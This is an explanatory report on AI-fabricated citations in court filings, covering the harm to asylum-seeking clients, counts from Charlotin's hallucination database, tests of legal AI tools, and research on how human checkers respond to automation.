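An asylum seeker who speaks little English can check the date of his arrest in his lawyer's appeal brief if someone translates it for him, but he has no practical way to know whether a cited case such as "Lay v. Holder" exists. Magpul, the company in the *Mitchell* case, could hire two new law firms when its lawyer's citations turned out to be false. An asylum seeker may have spent everything on the first lawyer, and if he loses he may be deported to the country he fled.

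A fake citation can hurt an immigrant even if his case is good. The judges will ignore the citation and may not look for a real decision to replace it. They may also strike the whole brief, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Grant v. City of Long Beach* (2024), where almost all the citations were false or inaccurate.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the family in *Lnu* in November 2025, halting their deportation, and the later disciplinary order did not change this, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026).

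Heriberto Perez-Castillo, a Mexican citizen, petitioned the Seventh Circuit for review. His opening brief contained two dozen fabricated quotations and wrongly presented seven cases as that court's precedents, according to the opinion in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche* (FindLaw). The court fined his lawyer $5,000, and Sawicki (2026), in *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*, reported that it rejected the petition on the merits. Perez-Castillo paid for an honest brief and did not get one, though an honest brief might not have changed the outcome.

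A client who discovers the problem later can ask the immigration courts to reopen the case, but usually only once. The Board held in *M-M-L-J-* (2026), summarised in the Justice Department's *Volume 29*, that the one-motion limit has only a narrow exception, for battered spouses, children and parents. If that motion fails because the lawyer cited invented cases, the client may not get another.

Suspending the lawyer can hurt clients too, since they have to find a replacement while their deadlines keep running. The Board dismissed Sethi's claims about this as speculative and short on detail, and it has long been unsympathetic to such arguments. An adjudicator in a later Justice Department disciplinary case quoted *Kronegold* for the point that almost any lawyer could avoid suspension if the lawyer's own financial hardship were enough. If client hardship were enough, the lawyers with the most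 vulnerable clients would be the hardest to suspend. Hardship is a better reason to allow time for handing over cases than to cancel the suspension. The Ninth Circuit delayed its own suspension by ten days, which is very little for a firm with many pending cases.

The courts gave the clients little else. Ninth Circuit rules allow the judges to order restitution, but the fines went to the court. Sethi and Rounds had to send a copy of the disciplinary order to every client with a pending case, so that they could ask someone else to check their briefs. The order is 30 pages of legal English, and it did not require the lawyers to provide a translation or a summary.

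## How well people check AI output when they must sign for it

Mike Sethi signed his briefs, attesting that he had reviewed them, but he had not read the cases they cited. Nobody knows how many other signers do the same. The evidence comes from court decisions, tests of AI tools, and experiments on people who review a machine's work.

### Charlotin's count

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a public database in April 2025 of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The latest available split between lawyers and people representing themselves covers only the United States. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the database on October 12 and found 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves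 and 587 involved lawyers.

The lawyers' share was 40% in 2025 and 38% in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026). Lawyers probably write most of the papers that American courts receive, so a filing by someone without a lawyer seems more likely to end up in the database.

New cases have become less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. In June, Liu and colleagues reported steady growth, but they plotted a running total, which cannot fall.

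Some of the decline may be due to a change in the kind of error. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of la[w]". Judges are less likely to notice these errors, so fewer of them would reach the database.

### What the database leaves out

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court discussed AI use in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. He makes a few exceptions for unconfirmed allegations and warns that he does not track all fake citations. A fabrication therefore reaches the database only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision. The database's 2,334 cases would represent about 23,000 fabricated filings if one in ten gets that far, or about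 233,000 if one in a hundred does.

Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered. The caseload partly supports his view. Langham counted 524 American cases in 2025, when about 633,000 civil cases were pending in the federal courts. Even if all 524 had been federal civil cases, judges would have caught fabrications in fewer than one case per thousand. But that rate covers only the fabrications that were caught, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed or how many filings people prepared with AI.

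The falling count also does not show that signers are checking more. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models, and judges may also have stopped writing about a mistake they now see often. Fear of punishment is a less obvious explanation. Langham describes a crackdown, but judges imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the 668 from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a fine.

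*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that authors included 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of a random sample of briefs would reveal far more about how well lawyers check them than another thousand entries in Charlotin's database.

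### Tests of legal AI tools

The best-known test of commercial legal research tools is a 2024 Stanford study that the Ninth Circuit cited in Sethi's case. The researchers put just over 200 legal questions to tools that retrieve real documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They registered their plan in advance and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. The tools, some of which vendors had marketed as hallucination-free, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on 43%.

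Those numbers are now out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers tested what appear to be older versions of the products. The newer versions still make mistakes. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw's owner. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These cases show that errors from such products get into briefs, but we can't calculate an error rate from them.

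A tool's confidence is a poor guide to which answers need checking. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian contract law. The models did well on settled principles and older cases, but on law that a 2018 statute had changed, the rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7%. A lawyer who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed these errors.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written statements of what cases had held. GPT-5, with tools for searching legal databases, caught 84.4% of the bad citations. It caught 52.8% of wrong page numbers, its weakest category, partly because free databases often omit the official page numbers.

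It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 55%. This implies around six in ten alarms were false. The share would be even higher in practice, because about a quarter of the citations in the test were bad and real briefs contain far fewer. A busy lawyer might start dismissing the alarms.

A few of the alarms exposed mistakes that lawyers had missed in briefs written before generative AI. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports more than ten typos in these briefs, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report for a case in volume 276.

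The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 lets lawyers check AI output less when they have good reason to trust the tool. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that rules like this oblige lawyers to rely on "a body of evidence that does not exist", because no independent researchers publish error rates for the tasks lawyers actually do.

### A brief with 30 citations

If an AI tool fabricates 1% of its citations and the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with *n* citations contains at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.99^*n*. For 30 citations, that is about 26%. At the 6.57% rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the chance for 30 citations is about 87%.

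If the errors cluster, fewer briefs will contain a fabrication, but those that do will contain more. Either way, a tool with a 1% error rate produces an average of 0.3 fabrications per brief.

The chance that a filing contains at least one fabricated citation depends as much on the number of citations as on the error rate. If a new model fabricates 0.5% of its citations instead of 1%, but cites 60 cases instead of 30, the chance stays at about 26% (1 − 0.995^60 ≈ 1 − 0.99^30). Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document.

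Suppose a checker misses one fabrication in ten, and a colleague with the same miss rate checks the brief again. As in the *Mitchell* case, the second check helps little if both miss the same things.

| Checking | Fabrications left per 10,000 citations | Chance that a 30-citation brief contains one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 26% |
| One checker | 10 | 3% |
| Two checkers, independent misses | 1 | 0.3% |
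| Two checkers, where the second misses 80% of what the first missed | 8 | 2.4% |

In the last row, the firm pays for two checks and gets little more than the benefit of one. Checkers miss the same errors when they use the same method or the same source. Two paralegals who search only for case names will both pass a real case with an invented quotation. Two AI tools that rely on the same free database will both miss wrong page numbers. A second check is more useful if it differs from the first, such as having a person read the passages after software has confirmed that the cases exist.

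### What people do with AI advice

Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial with 127 law students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. The students completed six assignments of the kind a junior lawyer gets, such as drafting an email to a client or analysing a complaint. For each assignment, the researchers randomly gave them no AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) reports that both tools substantially improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments. Productivity rose by 34% to 140%, according to Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?*

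The trial was designed to measure quality and speed, but it also indirectly measured checking, because the students could correct the AI's work before handing it in. Students using o1-preview still submitted some hallucinated material, while those using Vincent submitted about as much as students without AI. The choice of tool therefore mattered even with a human reviewing the output. The students did not risk a fine or the loss of a licence, so practising lawyers might check more carefully, though they also have more deadlines.

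A checker has to know enough law to recognise a mistake, and regular use of AI might erode that knowledge. A 2026 trial by Schwarcz and other Minnesota professors is somewhat reassuring. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes how about 100 upper-level students synthesised legal materials, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it. The trial covered a short sequence of tasks, so it can't rule out a slower loss of skill over years of practice.

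Experts outside law often follow bad advice from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right, and even the most experienced got only about 45%.

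Bad AI advice can still make people less accurate when they are paid to be right. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave volunteers reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In their first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. In a later experiment, payments for correct answers and immediate feedback improved performance but did not eliminate the loss of accuracy from bad advice.

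Lawyers have a big advantage over these volunteers and radiologists because they can open a cited case and see whether it supports the brief's claim. A radiologist reading a mammogram can't look up the right answer. Most of the failures in the court cases came from not checking the citations, which should be easier to fix than poor judgment.

### Why better tools can make checkers less alert

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If lawyers missed AI fabrications at the same rates, a drop in fabrications from 50% of the items they checked to 1% would reduce the number left in finished briefs only about twelvefold.

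Reading every case also starts to look wasteful. At ten minutes per case, reading 30 cases takes five hours. If a tool fabricates 1% of its citations, the lawyer will spend about 17 hours reading for each fabrication found, and at 0.1% about 167 hours. Each brief with no fabrications makes the reading seem less necessary, even though it also catches misused cases.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022), 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés with the help of AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI.

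A more accurate tool can lead to worse filings if lawyers check its output less. If a lawyer uses a tool that fabricates 5% of its citations and catches nine in ten of the fabrications, about 14% of the lawyer's 30-citation briefs will contain a fabrication. If the lawyer switches to a tool that fabricates 1% and stops checking, that share rises to 26%. The more accurate tool lowers the share only if the lawyer still catches at least about half of its fabrications.

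### Does having to answer for the result help?

The experiments closest to a signing duty come from aviation research. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) gave students a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors caused by trusting the aid. This is the best available support for the idea that certification makes people check more carefully, and it suggests that a certificate should name what the signer must get right.

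An earlier simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) is less encouraging for professionals. Telling airline pilots they would have to account for their decisions made no measurable difference. But the pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The study included only 25 pilots, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. If the pattern holds for law, another certificate would do little to improve checking by lawyers, who already answer to a bar, but would help more with people filing on their own.

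It is also unclear whether the timing of a signature matters. Judge Starr wanted his certificate at the start of a case, and other courts want one with each brief. A 2012 paper claimed that people report more honestly when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers later failed to replicate the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 over fabricated data in one of its experiments.

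Coming across fabricated citations may teach people to check AI output better than a rule does. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. But the causation could run the other way, since students who check more will find more fabrications. People also tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

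### Disclosure costs trust

Several courts require filers to disclose AI use, and whether people comply will depend partly on how much disclosure hurts them. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged professors, job applicants, businesses and others who had or hadn't disclosed using AI. People consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory and across several ways of wording it. The loss of trust was smaller among evaluators who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

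Being exposed by someone else reduced trust even more than disclosing voluntarily, but this gives people a reason to disclose only if they expect to be found out. If exposure reduces trust three times as much as disclosure, hiding AI use loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. For a brief with no errors, that chance is probably close to zero, because AI detectors are unreliable on legal text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings.

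So a disclosure rule probably works worst on the people it is meant for. Careful lawyers will disclose and lose some of the judge's trust, and that loss gives a lawyer with something to hide a reason to stay silent. The experiments did not test judges reading briefs, though, and judges who use AI themselves may be more forgiving.

### No study compares filings before and after an order

No published study appears to compare filings in the same court before and after a judge adopted a standing order on AI. Such a comparison would be the most useful evidence in the debate over those orders.

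The existing evidence is weak. In October 2025, Stanford CIS studied 114 American cases of AI errors by lawyers and noted that the problem had persisted despite standing orders and ethics opinions. This shows only that the orders don't stop every error.

Researchers could use the Tenth Circuit's new certification rule to test whether such rules make lawyers check their citations more carefully. They could draw random samples of briefs from the Tenth Circuit and from appeals courts without such a rule, for the year before and the year after, and check every citation. Software can find most nonexistent cases, and people could read a smaller sample for misused ones. Comparing the change in the Tenth Circuit with the change elsewhere would largely remove the effect of improving models, which reach every court at once. The comparison could still overstate the rule's effect, because the Tenth Circuit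 adopted it after seeing unchecked filings, and if errors were unusually frequent then, they may fall anyway. Researchers should take the "before" sample from filings that predate the court's proposal, since some lawyers will have changed their habits when they heard about it.

### More filings for the same number of readers

If filings increase, judges and examiners will have more errors to find, even if signers check as carefully as before. AI drafting is now common in the courts that researchers have studied. *From Process to Evidence* cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which a detector flagged about 1% as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026.

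The Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara County complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022. They tried to avoid the usual problems with detectors by comparing each filing with known AI-written filings from Charlotin's database and with filings that predate ChatGPT. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases.

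*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that cases involving people without lawyers have increased since generative AI arrived and that these people file more papers, which puts a larger burden on federal trial courts, according to the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings, concluded that AI may help more people into court without necessarily helping them win. Some of the extra filings will contain real claims that people could not have written up before.

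People who file without lawyers are also the least able to check AI output. *From Process to Evidence* found no research on whether they can judge the quality of AI-written legal text. Liu and colleagues point out that when these filers don't check, the opposing lawyers, the judges and their clerks must do it.

The US patent office has less data on AI, but there are reports of some strain on its trademark side. *US TTAB is doing more with less, but faces increasing AI hallucinations* (Robertson, 2026) reported that the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board handled a record number of cases in 2025 with slightly fewer staff, while more of the filings contained false citations. Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* describes a two-year rise in the share of applications for trademarks that the applicant has not started using. Trademark lawyers suspect that AI tools and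 bulk filing are behind the rise, but have not shown that either is the cause.

Patent examiners were already short of time. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied whether time pressure leads examiners to grant invalid patents. They put the average time at about 19 hours per application and found that when a promotion cut an examiner's time, the examiner searched less and granted more patents. Checking 30 references in an applicant's reply at ten minutes each would take five of those hours.
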